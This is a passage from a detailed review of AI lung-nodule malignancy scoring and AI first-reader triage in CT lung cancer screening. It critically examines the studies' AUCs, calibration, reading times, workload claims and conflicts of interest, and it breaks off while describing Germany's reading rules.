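Granulomas and lymph nodes cause most false-positive screens, and even a perfect detector would mark them because they are real nodules. Developers have therefore also trained neural networks to estimate how likely a nodule is to be cancer. With a reliable estimate, a screening programme could let someone with a low-risk 8 mm nodule wait for the next yearly scan instead of calling them back after three months.

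### What goes into the score

Doctors had risk calculators before they had neural networks. One of the most widely used is the PanCan model, also called the Brock model, which dates from 2013 and comes from a Canadian screening study of 1,871 people. Four of its inputs describe the person: age, sex, family history of lung cancer, and emphysema. The other five are the nodule's diameter, its density type, whether its edge is spiky, whether it lies in an upper lobe, and how many nodules the person has. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

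z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an input expressed as a number, and each b is a weight fitted to the Canadian data. If z is −3, the risk is 4.7%, and if z is −2, it is 11.9%. A radiologist first has to find the nodule, measure it and judge its edge, so errors in those steps affect the calculated risk.

The PanCan model is hard for a neural network to beat. González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, using the first scans of 1,159 participants in a German screening trial. The model separated benign from malignant nodules very well, and its predicted cancer risks were close to the actual cancer rates.

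A neural network can instead estimate malignancy risk from the image. *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. It takes a 5 cm cube of the scan centred on the nodule. One part of the network processes flat images taken from the cube, another processes it in 3D, and the output is a malignancy risk from 0% to 100%.

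The network learns much as a detector does, but it needs different labels. Radiologists can agree that a spot is a nodule, but only a biopsy or long follow-up shows whether it is cancer. The LIDC-IDRI collection is a poor source of these labels: *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) counts only 77 malignant and 36 benign cases in it with a diagnosis confirmed from tissue. The NLST recorded who developed cancer but did not outline the tumours on the scans, so someone has to match each cancer to a nodule. The Radboud network was trained on 16,077 NLST nodules, of which 1,249 were malignant.

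### The test on three European trials

In *External test of a deep learning algorithm* (*Radiology*, September 2025), Antonissen and colleagues compared the Radboud network with the PanCan model. They used the first scans of 4,146 people from three screening trials: a Danish trial, the Italian MILD trial and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial. The scans contained 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules.

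The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign nodule, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Nodules | Cancers diagnosed | AUC, network | AUC, PanCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | Within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All sizes | Within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
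| All sizes | At any time during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 15 mm | At any time during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Benign nodules matched to the cancers by size | At any time during screening | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Across nodules of all sizes, the two performed almost equally, and only the two-year difference was statistically significant. Most of the benign nodules were probably tiny, and size alone distinguishes tiny nodules from most cancers. The network's advantage was clearer for nodules between 5 and 15 mm, the sizes for which follow-up decisions are most uncertain.

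For the last comparison, the researchers matched the 180 cancers with 360 benign nodules of similar size. PanCan's AUC fell to 0.60 because it depends heavily on diameter. The network's AUC was 0.79, so it had learned something about malignancy besides size, but it still ranked the benign nodule higher in about one in five cancer-benign pairs. This result matters for screening because the benign nodules that cause false-positive screens are mostly the larger ones.

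An earlier test suggests that radiologists also find size-matched nodules hard to classify. In *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021), the network had an AUC of 0.86 on these nodules and thoracic radiologists had an AUC of 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Where the 39.4% comes from

Antonissen and colleagues also chose a threshold for each model that caught every cancer diagnosed within a year. At those thresholds, the network classified 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, and PanCan classified 47.4%. The rest are false positives:

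| | Low risk | False positives | False positives per 1,000 benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanCan | 47.4% | 52.6% | 526 |
| Network | 68.1% | 31.9% | 319 |

The relative reduction is (52.6 − 31.9) ÷ 52.6 = 39.4%.

The 39.4% figure compares one risk model with another in 5 to 15 mm nodules, at thresholds that few programmes would use, so it does not show that a programme would have 39.4% fewer false-positive screens. Under Lung-RADS, a solid 5.5 mm nodule normally leads to no early repeat scan, so a low score would not change the follow-up. To estimate the reduction in false-positive screens, researchers would have to apply the score to people whom the current size rules send for extra scans or tests.

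The thresholds are also a problem because a single unusual tumour can determine the result. To catch every cancer, a threshold can be no higher than the lowest score given to any cancer. Healthcare in Europe's *Lung cancer screening* (2025) shows a 6.8 mm cancer from the study that scored 15.9% with the network but 1.2% with PanCan. If doctors diagnosed that cancer within a year, PanCan's threshold had to be 1.2% or lower, and many benign nodules would score above that.

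A screening programme has to set its threshold before it knows who has cancer. If it uses the lowest score among n earlier cancers, the next cancer has a 1 ÷ (n + 1) chance of scoring even lower, provided the patients and scanners stay the same. With 50 earlier cancers, that chance is about 2%, so "100% sensitivity" would become about 98% on average. A different scanner or patient group could lower sensitivity further. The 100% figure also counts only cancers diagnosed within a year, and some diagnosed later may have scored below the threshold.

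### Other limits of the study

The network scored nodules that people had already marked. In practice, a radiologist or a detector has to find the nodule first, and radiologists often disagree about which nodules to mark. In *LUCQUE* (2026), which describes a screening dataset from Québec, two readers both marked 32 nodules, one alone marked another 29, and the other alone marked seven. Even when the same reader went over the scans twice, they marked 21 nodules only the second time and six only the first.

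*Towards radiologist-level cancer risk assessment in CT lung screening using deep learning* (2018) combined the same risk network with two detectors, which supplied the nodules. One detector missed some cancers, especially large tumours outside the size range of its training data. The missed cancers were few, but those patients received very low risk scores, and the overall results were substantially worse with that detector.

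The participants also differ from people in a screening programme today. The three trials began in the 2000s, the participants' pooled median age was 58, and 78% were men. The developers had also used the Danish trial for their 2021 test, so its scans were not entirely new to them.

No doctor acted on the scores, and a retrospective comparison of AUCs can't show how often radiologists would be right to trust or reject them. The examples in Healthcare in Europe all show the network doing better than PanCan, including a benign 19 mm nodule that PanCan scored at 32.7% and the network at 4.7%. But AuntMinnie published examples of the network's errors from the 2021 test. The network rated an 11 mm cancer as benign, although most clinicians found it moderately suspicious, and rated a benign 16 mm lesion as highly suspicious, although the clinicians had judged it correctly. In a press release from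 the RSNA, the radiological society that publishes *Radiology*, Antonissen said that the tools need prospective validation.

### Are the percentages right?

The AUC measures only whether cancers score higher than benign nodules. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but guidelines use the risk percentages. British guidelines, for example, recommend more intensive tests when the PanCan risk reaches 10%.

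Dinnessen and colleagues checked the Radboud network's predicted cancer risks on 49 malignant and 359 benign nodules of 5 to 15 mm, which a Dutch hospital had found on scans taken for other reasons. To imitate normal practice, they resampled the benign nodules until cancers made up 1.1% of the total. Among nodules with an average predicted risk of 25%, only about 5% were cancer.

Much of this error could come from the training data. The odds that a nodule was malignant were 0.084 to 1 in the training data (about 7.8% of nodules) and 0.011 to 1 in the Dutch simulation, or 0.13 times as high. Multiplying the odds for a predicted risk of 25% (0.333) by 0.13 gives 0.044, or a risk of about 4%, which is close to what the researchers observed. A score of 10% would likewise mean a risk of about 1.4%, so a hospital that applied the British limit to uncorrected scores would send many low-risk people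 for tests.

Recalibration can correct the percentages without changing which nodules score highest. At 92% specificity for both, the network identified 57% of the 49 cancers and PanCan identified 49%, a difference of only about four cancers, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### Scoring the whole scan

Some networks estimate a person's risk from the entire scan, without anyone marking the nodules. Google published an early example in 2019. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* reports that it had an AUC of about 0.94 and reduced false positives by about 11% and false negatives by about 5% compared with expert readers. However, Bodard and colleagues point out that it matched but did not outperform radiologists who could also see an earlier scan, as they normally can after the first round of screening. Google did not release the model publicly.

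Researchers in Boston released Sybil (2023), which uses a single low-dose CT scan, with no clinical data, to estimate the risk of lung cancer for each of the next six years. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk* reports an AUC of 0.92 for cancers within one year and 0.86 within two, on NLST scans held back from training.

Later tests of Sybil gave very different results. ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* describes a 2025 test at a Chicago hospital where 62% of participants were Black. Participants in earlier American tests were more than 90% white. In the Chicago test, Sybil's AUC was 0.94, and the results remained strong when cancers found within three months of the scan were excluded.

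In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, however, Sybil's one-year AUC was only 0.666. The patients were a prospective hospital cohort whose nodules had not gone away, so few were easy cases. Many had scans with injected contrast, unlike Sybil's training scans, but excluding the contrast scans raised the AUC only to 0.678. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites evidence that Sybil's scores also change with slice thickness and reconstruction kernel, the same scanner settings that affect detection and measured size.

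### Eight models, nine groups of patients

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, ran eight models on nine groups of patients and found no overall winner. They retrained several of the networks to predict cancer within two years, since a model that looks further ahead has a harder task. The table shows six of the groups:

| Patients | PanCan | Sybil | Best model |
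|---|---|---|---|
| NLST participants with nodules | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 (Sybil) |
| Vanderbilt screening programme, 2015–2018 | Not tested | 0.78 | 0.81 (scan and clinical data) |
| Incidental nodules, Vanderbilt | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 (scan, clinical data and blood test) |
| Incidental nodules, Pittsburgh | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 (scan, clinical data and blood test) |
| Incidental nodules, 12 centres, matched by size | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.82 (series of scans) |
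| Nodules that doctors chose to biopsy | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 (Sybil) |

The first two rows are the most relevant to screening. Sybil's AUC fell from 0.88 in the trial that supplied its training data to 0.78 in an ordinary programme. Only 24 people in that programme had cancer, but the drop is a good reason not to assume that results from old trials still hold.

The model with the blood test looks best for incidental nodules, but some of the Vanderbilt patients were also used to train it. Li, Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to keep training and test patients apart. The 0.94 result from Pittsburgh is more convincing because the model was not trained on those patients, although there were only 117 of them.

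No model did well on the biopsied nodules, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.62. Doctors had already ruled out the obviously harmless nodules, and 62% of the patients had cancer. An accurate score would be especially valuable at this stage, because a false positive means a needless invasive procedure. Models that use a series of scans might do better, but the researchers lacked the data to test them on this group.

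Sybil also performed worse on small cell cancers, which grow faster than non-small cell cancers and often don't first appear as an isolated nodule. In the NLST group, its AUC was 0.73 for small cell cancers and 0.90 for non-small cell cancers. The small cell figure is based on only 18 cases, but a programme that postponed scans for people with low scores would need to watch for these cancers.

The meta-analysis *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* also found that performance depends on the setting. Pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 84% for nodules found at screening, but 90% and 70%, respectively, for incidental nodules.

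### Detection and diagnosis in one system

A combined system finds nodules, scores their malignancy, and reports mainly the suspicious ones. Marking a benign granuloma is correct for a detector alone, but it counts as an error in a combined system if the malignancy score is high. False marks are therefore a better guide to false-positive screens for a combined system than for a detector alone.

Bodard and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Median Technologies, described such a system in a preprint in December 2025. It combines many small networks and other classifiers. On 2,159 NLST patients kept out of training, its AUC was 0.98. On the 2,065 of these patients for whom it could be compared with other models, its AUC was also 0.98, compared with 0.96 for Google's model and 0.94 for both Sybil and PanCan.

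The AUC was 0.945 on 273 patients from other sources. It was 0.969 for the Americans but 0.874 for the Europeans, who all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a smoking-related disease that includes emphysema. Such patients are common in screening, so the European figure matters despite the small sample. Sensitivity for malignant nodules also fell, from 99.3% on the NLST scans to 90.2% on the outside ones, at a rate of one false mark per two scans.

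A better malignancy score might spare some patients with small benign nodules an invasive procedure, but it might also miss cancers. Nine benign nodules under 10 mm in the NLST test had led to invasive procedures, and the system would have rated six of them as benign. But it also rated four of the 19 malignant nodules in that size range as benign. The researchers chose the threshold for these results using the test data. They also excluded patients whose only cancers were purely hazy or larger than 30 mm, so the results provide little evidence of how the system performs on those tumours.

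Median has since tested its commercial product, eyonis LCS, with a threshold set in advance. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary (2026), the AUC was 0.904, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 80.3% in 342 people with cancer and 805 without. The company had deliberately included extra cancers and selected for nodule size and spiky edges, so these figures do not directly predict performance in a normal screening programme.

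In its announcement, Median Technologies (2026) gave higher figures for a "screening reference population", with 93.3% sensitivity, 92.4% specificity and a negative predictive value of 99.9%. It wrongly took the last number to mean only one false positive per 1,000. Negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't have cancer, so 99.9% means one missed cancer per 1,000 negative results. A specificity of 92.4% means 76 false positives for every 1,000 people without cancer.

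### What happens when radiologists see the score

The FDA summary also describes a study in which 16 American radiologists read scans from 480 patients with and without eyonis LCS:

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| Sensitivity | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 49.5% | 53.6% |

Specificity rose by 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 8.0), and sensitivity did not change significantly. This is encouraging because software that only detects nodules has usually lowered radiologists' specificity. The result also agrees with the American and Japanese reader studies of another tool that gives a risk score.

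However, the radiologists' false-positive rate fell only from 50.5% to 46.4%, a relative reduction of about 8%. The gap between this and the 39.4% in the *Radiology* study could partly reflect the different software and patients. Radiologists may also already recognise many of the nodules that a network scores as benign, or they may call people back despite a low score because missing a cancer is worse than ordering a scan that turns out to be unnecessary.

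These were old scans, and the radiologists' decisions did not affect any patients. Prospective studies of Sybil have begun. FindATrial's *Precision lung cancer screening using AI risk scores and blood biomarkers* lists the CREST AI study, sponsored by the University of Illinois at Chicago, which plans to enrol 2,500 people aged 50 to 80. Veeva's *Advancing precision based lung cancer screening implementation* lists the study's aims as testing feasibility, acceptability and outcomes, both in people who qualify for screening now and in a wider group. Neither listing gives results yet. Because the study does not randomly assign people to screening with or without the score, its results will not easily show whether the score itself reduces false-positive screens.

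## Does the software save time, and can it clear normal scans alone?

Software that leaves the number of false-positive screens unchanged could still be worth having if it saved radiologists time, either by making each scan quicker to read or by clearing normal scans so that nobody has to read them. The evidence for quicker reading is weak. The evidence for clearing scans looks better, but it comes from studies in which radiologists still read every scan.

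### Computing time and reading time

Developers sometimes report how long their software takes to process a scan. The network that Xu and colleagues tested in Nanjing, for example, took an average of 4 seconds per patient. Processing time matters little in screening, because the software can process a scan before anyone opens it. Even a program that took five minutes per scan could process 288 scans a day on one computer.

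In their October 2026 meta-analysis, Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time radiologists spent per scan when they used the software. Using it as a second reader added 78 seconds (95% confidence interval −58 to 213), based on three studies. Using it as a concurrent reader saved 11 seconds (−476 to 499), based on two.

The second interval is implausibly wide for a task that takes a few minutes. The method that Singh and colleagues used multiplies the standard error by 12.7 when there are only two studies and by 4.3 when there are three, instead of the usual 1.96. The usual multiplier would give an interval of about 16 to 139 seconds for second reading, which excludes zero. That interval would be too narrow for so few studies, but second reading probably does take longer. Unaided readings took 135 to 235 seconds in these studies, so an extra 78 seconds would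 lengthen them by about a third to more than a half.

### Why second reading takes longer

In second-reader mode, the radiologist has already finished a full reading when the marks appear, so the software can only add work:

reading time = unaided reading + number of marks × time per mark

If a radiologist takes 5 seconds to check a mark (an invented figure), a product with 0.5 false marks per scan adds 2.5 seconds per scan, and one with 7 adds 35 seconds. Over 10,000 scans, the first adds about 7 hours and the second about 97. Correct marks can take longer to deal with, because the radiologist has to measure an overlooked nodule, look for it on earlier scans and describe it in the report.

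One study compared all three ways of using the software on the same patients. Hall (2025), in *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?*, describes how Lee and colleagues in Seoul used the scans of 366 people from a 2017 screening trial. Five radiologists shared the scans and read them once with and once without a Korean product called LuCAS-Plus. The researchers then used these readings to simulate each mode:

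| Mode | What radiologists read | Mean time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| No software | Every scan | 164 seconds |
| Concurrent reader | Every scan, with marks visible | 161 seconds |
| Second reader | Every scan, and some of them again | 225 seconds |
| First reader | Only scans that the software flagged | 143 seconds |

According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, radiologists in the second-reader simulation had to reinterpret 38.8% of the scans because the software had put those scans in a higher Lung-RADS category. The extra 61 seconds per scan therefore equals about 157 seconds per repeated reading, nearly as long as the first reading. A radiologist who checked only the marked places would probably be faster. But the simulation left out marks that did not raise the category, which a radiologist would normally have to check too.

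### Does concurrent reading save time?

The software's marks on a scan could save time if the radiologist searched less, but the radiologist would then be more likely to overlook nodules that the software missed. A radiologist who searches as carefully as before saves time only on measuring and reporting.

The randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues, in which software roughly doubled the share of people recommended for a follow-up scan, had reading time as its main outcome. Radiologists took an average of 187 seconds with the software and 172 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.23). The trial was open-label and took place at one hospital, so the radiologists knew which scans had software results (ReachMD, *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening*, 2026).

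Yee reports two explanations from the researchers. The software may not have been well integrated with the hospital's image system, and radiologists may look harder at a result when it affects a real patient. The radiologists also had more to report, because they recorded nodules in many more people when they used the software.

Reader studies have tended to give better results. The Warwick review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, found that radiologists read faster with software, but it rated all its studies at high risk of bias. In the 2026 study by Schroeder and colleagues, mean reading time fell from 133 to 116 seconds, according to Yee. But the study excluded larger benign nodules, so the radiologists had few harmless nodules to measure and consider.

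The largest study found that the software saved time in routine work. Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 19,190 chest CT scans from before the introduction of Veye Lung Nodules with 20,133 from afterwards (described in Hall, 2026, *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*). The adjusted median reporting time fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. It fell by 25% for thoracic radiologists but by only 2.6% for general radiologists.

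The times came from computer logs and included interruptions, which helps explain why they are so much longer than those in reader studies. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes over the same period, and one result suggests that such changes occurred. Reporting time for scans synchronised with the heartbeat fell from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors usually order these scans to examine the heart or the aorta, so a nodule detector seems unlikely to have saved that much time. The researchers did not check whether the faster reports were as accurate, and many of the patients came from oncology and lung clinics rather than screening.

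### The first-reader proposal

Most screening scans show nothing that needs action, so a programme could save far more time by letting the software clear those scans. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* calls this the best strategy for reducing workload, but says it requires the highest accuracy.

In the Seoul simulation, the software cleared only 15.3% of scans, and the average reading time fell by 13%. The cleared scans would have taken about 137 seconds each, compared with 164 for the average scan. Normal scans are quicker to read, so the share of scans cleared somewhat overstates the time saved.

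This mode also had the highest specificity (90.3%) and the lowest share of people called back (20.8%), because radiologists can't raise false alarms on scans they don't read. Sensitivity for scans in category 3 or 4 was 62.9%, compared with 64.8% in concurrent mode and 66.4% in second-reader mode, and it did not differ significantly from unaided reading. But the study included too few cancers to show whether clearing scans was safe.

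European researchers have reported much larger savings, mostly with Coreline Soft's Aview. They usually have the software clear any scan on which it finds no nodule of at least 100 mm³, the European size limit.

### 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN

*Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) compared Aview with radiologists on 3,678 first-round scans from the European screening trial 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. The software and the radiologists read the scans independently, and an expert panel provided the reference standard. The study counted negative misclassifications, using a size limit of 100 mm³.

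| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Negative misclassifications | 31 (0.8%) | 407 (11.1%) |
| Nodule over 300 mm³, needing referral | 3 | 4 |
| Nodule of 100 to 300 mm³, needing a repeat scan | 28 | 403 |
| Referred after the three-month repeat scan | 0 | 8 |
| Missed referrals, out of 102 | 3 (2.9%) | 12 (11.8%) |

The software clearly followed the size rule better than the radiologists did, but most of the radiologists' errors would have had no serious consequences. Of the 403 people with a medium-sized nodule whom the radiologists called negative, only eight needed referral after the repeat scan. Catching every nodule that the radiologists missed would mean about 33 repeat scans that lead to no referral for each referral gained, and a referral does not always end in a cancer diagnosis.

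The counts also contain no scan that both the software and the radiologists missed, since 31 and 407 add up exactly to the study's total of 438. If the panel had checked every scan, it would probably have found a few, so it may have examined only those on which the readers disagreed. A rough estimate of the missing scans is

missed by both ≈ missed by software only × missed by radiologists only ÷ found by both

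If 35% of people had an actionable nodule, as in the British trial described below, the software and the radiologists would both have found about 830. The formula then gives 31 × 407 ÷ 830, or about 15 scans that both missed. The formula is accurate only if the software and the radiologists miss nodules independently, but a faint nodule is hard for both, so the real number could be higher. Another 15 would raise the software's misses from 31 to 46 and the radiologists' from 407 to 422, so the software would still have missed far fewer.

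A more important problem is that the comparison treats the software and the radiologists as alternatives. In first-reader mode, the software clears some scans and a radiologist reads the rest. If the radiologists read the flagged scans exactly as they had before, they would still make their 407 errors and the software would add 31, for a total of 438. Missed referrals would rise from 12 to 15. If the radiologists instead accepted every correct mark, only the software's three missed referrals would remain. The true number depends on how often radiologists act on the marks, and in reader studies they have dismissed many correct ones.

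### What negative misclassifications leave out

The results from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN do not include how many negative scans the software flagged. That number is also needed to judge a first reader, because a program that flagged every scan would make no negative misclassifications but would save no time.

In *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI*, Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested Aview on scans of 283 people from a Moscow screening programme. As described earlier, the software wrongly put 53 nodules above the 100 mm³ limit. It wrongly put only eight below the limit, fewer than four of the five radiologists did. But it made 61 errors in total, more than any of the radiologists, who made between 28 and 50 each.

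Some of the 53 overestimates came from poor outlining. In one case, the software measured a vein as a nodule of 233 mm³, and in another it included part of an attached vessel and arrived at 149 mm³. A radiologist can correct both in first-reader mode, so these errors mainly add to the reading time. Four of the eight underestimates should be easy to fix, because the software measured the solid tissue correctly but classified the nodules as part-solid instead of solid.

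Lancaster and colleagues estimated that Aview could cut radiologists' workload by 77.4% to 86.7%. Everyone in their study had at least one nodule, so they added 283 imaginary people without any, to match the roughly 50% found in the NELSON trial:

upper limit = (283 imaginary scans + 200 negative scans + 8 missed scans) ÷ 566 = 86.7%

lower limit = (283 + 200 + 8 − 53 wrongly flagged scans) ÷ 566 = 77.4%

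Both limits assume that the software would clear every imaginary scan, and both count its eight misses as work saved. The upper limit also ignores the 53 scans that the software wrongly flagged. The software cleared 155 of the 283 real scans, or 55%. The study could not show whether any of the cleared people had cancer, because it had excluded everyone who developed lung cancer within two years.

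### The UK trial

The UK Lung Cancer Screening trial (UKLS) provides a better test because it includes cancers. Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Coreline's software on 1,252 first-round scans in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*. An expert panel, which did not know the individual results, found an actionable nodule on 437 scans and called the other 815 negative. The software made fewer errors than the human readers, and 92.0% of the scans it classified as negative were negative according to the panel.

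The paper's abstract gives a maximum workload reduction of 79%, but the software can't have cleared that many of the 1,252 scans. If 92% of the scans it cleared were among the 815 that the panel judged negative, it cleared at most 886 scans (815 ÷ 0.92), or 71% of the total.

*AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a trade summary of the study, attributes the difference to additional negative cases from the trial, which were included in the maximum estimate of 79% but not the minimum of 67%. Clearing 67% of 1,252 scans leaves about 413 for radiologists. For 413 to be only 21% of the total, there must be roughly 715 more scans, and the software has to clear them all. If it wrongly flagged 7% of them, the reduction would be about 76%. So 79% may be a reasonable upper estimate for the whole trial, but the software didn't achieve it on the scans in the study.

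A later paper makes it possible to estimate the number of errors. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow*, report that commercial software flagged 431 of the 1,252 UKLS participants (34%) for a nodule with at least 100 mm³ of solid tissue. That leaves 821 cleared scans, or 66%. Assuming that 92% of those were correct, the full results would be roughly as follows:

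| | Actionable nodule, according to the panel | Negative, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 371 | 60 |
| Cleared by the software | 66 | 755 |

In UKLS, the software would have missed about 15% of the people with an actionable nodule, close to the 14% in the Stockholm study. These misses amount to about 5% of all scans, compared with 0.8% in 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. The software versions may have differed, and the reference standards could also explain part of the gap. UKLS compared the software with several human readers, so fewer nodules went unreported.

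Jiang and colleagues examined how much work harmless lymph nodes along the fissures would create, because the software can't recognise them by shape. They found 57 typical nodes of at least 100 mm³, none of them malignant. Only 24 people (1.9%) had such a nodule and nothing else to flag. In the Japanese screening test, by contrast, most of the false marks were at the fissures, but probably on very small nodules, so the size limit seems to solve this problem well.

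### One cancer in 31

The UKLS scans included 31 cancers diagnosed in the first screening round. The software detected all 31 but classified one scan as negative because it measured the tumour at less than 100 mm³. In first-reader mode, that person would have received a normal result.

The abstract nevertheless concludes that using the software as a first reader "does not lead to missed lung cancers". Healthcare in Europe's *AI shows potential for workload reduction in lung cancer screening* reports that every confirmed cancer was among the flagged scans, which contradicts the abstract. The size rule caused this miss, and a radiologist who followed the rule strictly might have made the same decision, but a radiologist could also have noticed a suspicious shape.

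One miss in 31 is a rate of 3.2%, but the number is too small to be reassuring. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the miss rate q at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one miss or none:

(1 − q)³¹ + 31q(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.025

The solution is q = 16.7%, and a similar calculation gives a lower end of 0.08%. So the sensitivity for cancer could be anywhere from about 83% to 99.9%, and the result is compatible with missing one cancer in six. A study with a single miss would need about 110 cancers to bring the upper end down to 5%, or around 4,400 scans at the UKLS cancer rate.

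Lancaster and colleagues instead emphasise the negative predictive value of 99.8%, the share of people with a cleared scan who did not have cancer. It is high mainly because cancer is rare. A program that cleared 821 of the 1,252 scans at random would miss about 20 of the 31 cancers and still have a negative predictive value of 97.5%.

The 31 cancers may also be easier than average to find. If both the software and the trial's radiologists overlooked a tumour, it probably would not have been diagnosed in the first round, so it would not count as a miss. Later diagnoses could reveal such tumours. According to a lead researcher quoted in Healthcare in Europe, the trial followed people for more than five years, but the main result covers only the first round.

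### Results from other programmes

The largest comparison used 4,104 first-round scans from the Italian BioMILD trial, which experienced radiologists had already assigned Lung-RADS categories. Researchers later ran software on the same scans and checked both sets of readings against cancers diagnosed up to two years after the scan. *Potential for AI as First Reader in Lung Cancer Screening* (Leuzzi, 2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as the radiologists at detecting cancer and could have reduced their workload by 74.7%. Agreement between the software's and the radiologists' categories was only moderate.

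The two-year period is a strength because it can include cancers that everyone overlooked at first. But the summary of this conference poster does not give the number of cancers on the cleared scans, so readers cannot check its conclusion that the software can "safely" serve as a first reader.

In the Brazilian study by dos Santos and colleagues, the software would have cleared 507 of 779 scans (65%), including 11 that the radiologists considered positive. None of the nine people with cancer had a cleared scan, but with so few cases the software could still miss up to a third of cancers. In Stockholm, Grundberg and colleagues reported a possible workload reduction of 49%.

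The time saved depends partly on the rule for flagging a scan. If the software flags any visible nodule, most people's scans go to a radiologist, while a limit of 100 mm³ leaves out the many tiny nodules. The saving would probably also be smaller where damaged lungs and old infections are common, so a programme can't simply adopt the British or Italian figure.

### Repeat scans and nodule growth

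All these tests used people's first screening scans. In later rounds, the software also has to recognise new nodules and measure whether old ones have grown. Protocols set lower size limits for new nodules.

*AI performance for nodule volume doubling time* (2026) tested the second task on 939 follow-up scans of 710 UKLS participants. The volume doubling time (VDT) is the number of days a nodule would take to double in volume at its current rate of growth:

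VDT = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(V₂ ÷ V₁)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the two measured volumes and t is the number of days between the scans. The study counted a scan as positive if the largest nodule had at least 100 mm³ of solid tissue and a VDT of 400 days or less.

| Follow-up scan | Scans | False positives by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 361 | 28 (7.8%) |
| 12 months | 578 | 5 (0.9%) |

Measurement error probably explains much of this difference. A nodule with a VDT of 400 days grows by 17% in three months but by 88% in a year. A nodule that stays at 120 mm³ would look fast-growing if the software measured it as 141 mm³ at three months. Errors of about 15% were common in the phantom tests described earlier, but an error of 88% should be rare.

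At three months, the software missed one of the 11 scans that the panel considered positive, while the human readers missed between two and seven. It also found fast growth in seven of nine cancers, including three that the panel had classified as negative, mostly because they were under 100 mm³. These results are promising, but they are based on only 11 positive scans and nine cancers. They also don't cover people whose first scan the software had wrongly cleared, since those people would not have had a three-month scan.

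### Other diseases on a cleared scan

A chest CT also shows the heart, the large vessels and part of the upper abdomen. A nodule detector doesn't examine these, so a scan could be negative for nodules but show an aneurysm or a tumour between the lungs. The detector also may not be designed to find some lung cancers, such as very large tumours and those inside the airways.

In their Moscow paper, Lancaster and colleagues cite a British recommendation that radiologists review the heart whenever a CT scan shows it, and a study of NELSON scans that found little benefit in looking for disease outside the lungs. If a programme still wants the heart and the rest of the chest checked, a radiologist has to open every scan, and the programme loses much of the promised time saving.

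### Who carried out the studies

People with a financial interest in the software helped to produce much of this evidence. In the Moscow paper, Jaeyoun Yi declared roles as scientific director and shareholder of Coreline Soft, which makes Aview, and Matthijs Oudkerk declared the same roles at the Institute for Diagnostic Accuracy (iDNA) in Groningen. Both also co-wrote the 2025 UKLS study, according to Lancaster and colleagues, and Yi co-wrote the fissure study. iDNA was one of the institutions behind the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN comparison, which also tested Aview.

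These ties are a reason to want the full counts, including wrongly flagged scans, and a repeat of the work by researchers without a stake in the product. They don't make the results wrong, and the UKLS panel worked without knowing what the software had found. The BioMILD team came from Italian hospitals and universities, but its poster summary gives the least detail of the three large European comparisons.

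## What do health authorities require of the software?

Health authorities have had to decide what to do about the software before anyone knows whether it improves patients' health. Germany requires it in lung cancer screening. England lets screening centres use it if they collect evidence. In the United States, the FDA decides which products companies may sell, and hospitals choose whether to use them.

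### Germany's reading order

Germany prohibited lung cancer screening with CT until July 2024, because its radiation law allows such screening only if the environment ministry (BMUV) issues an ordinance. BMUV's *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024) permits yearly low-dose scans for people aged 50 to 75 who have smoked for at least 25 years and at least 15 pack-years, including those who quit less than ten years ago. Section 5 sets out how radiologists must read the scans:

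1. The first radiologist reads the scan without the software, then with it.
2. If the radiologist considers the result normal, the reading ends there.
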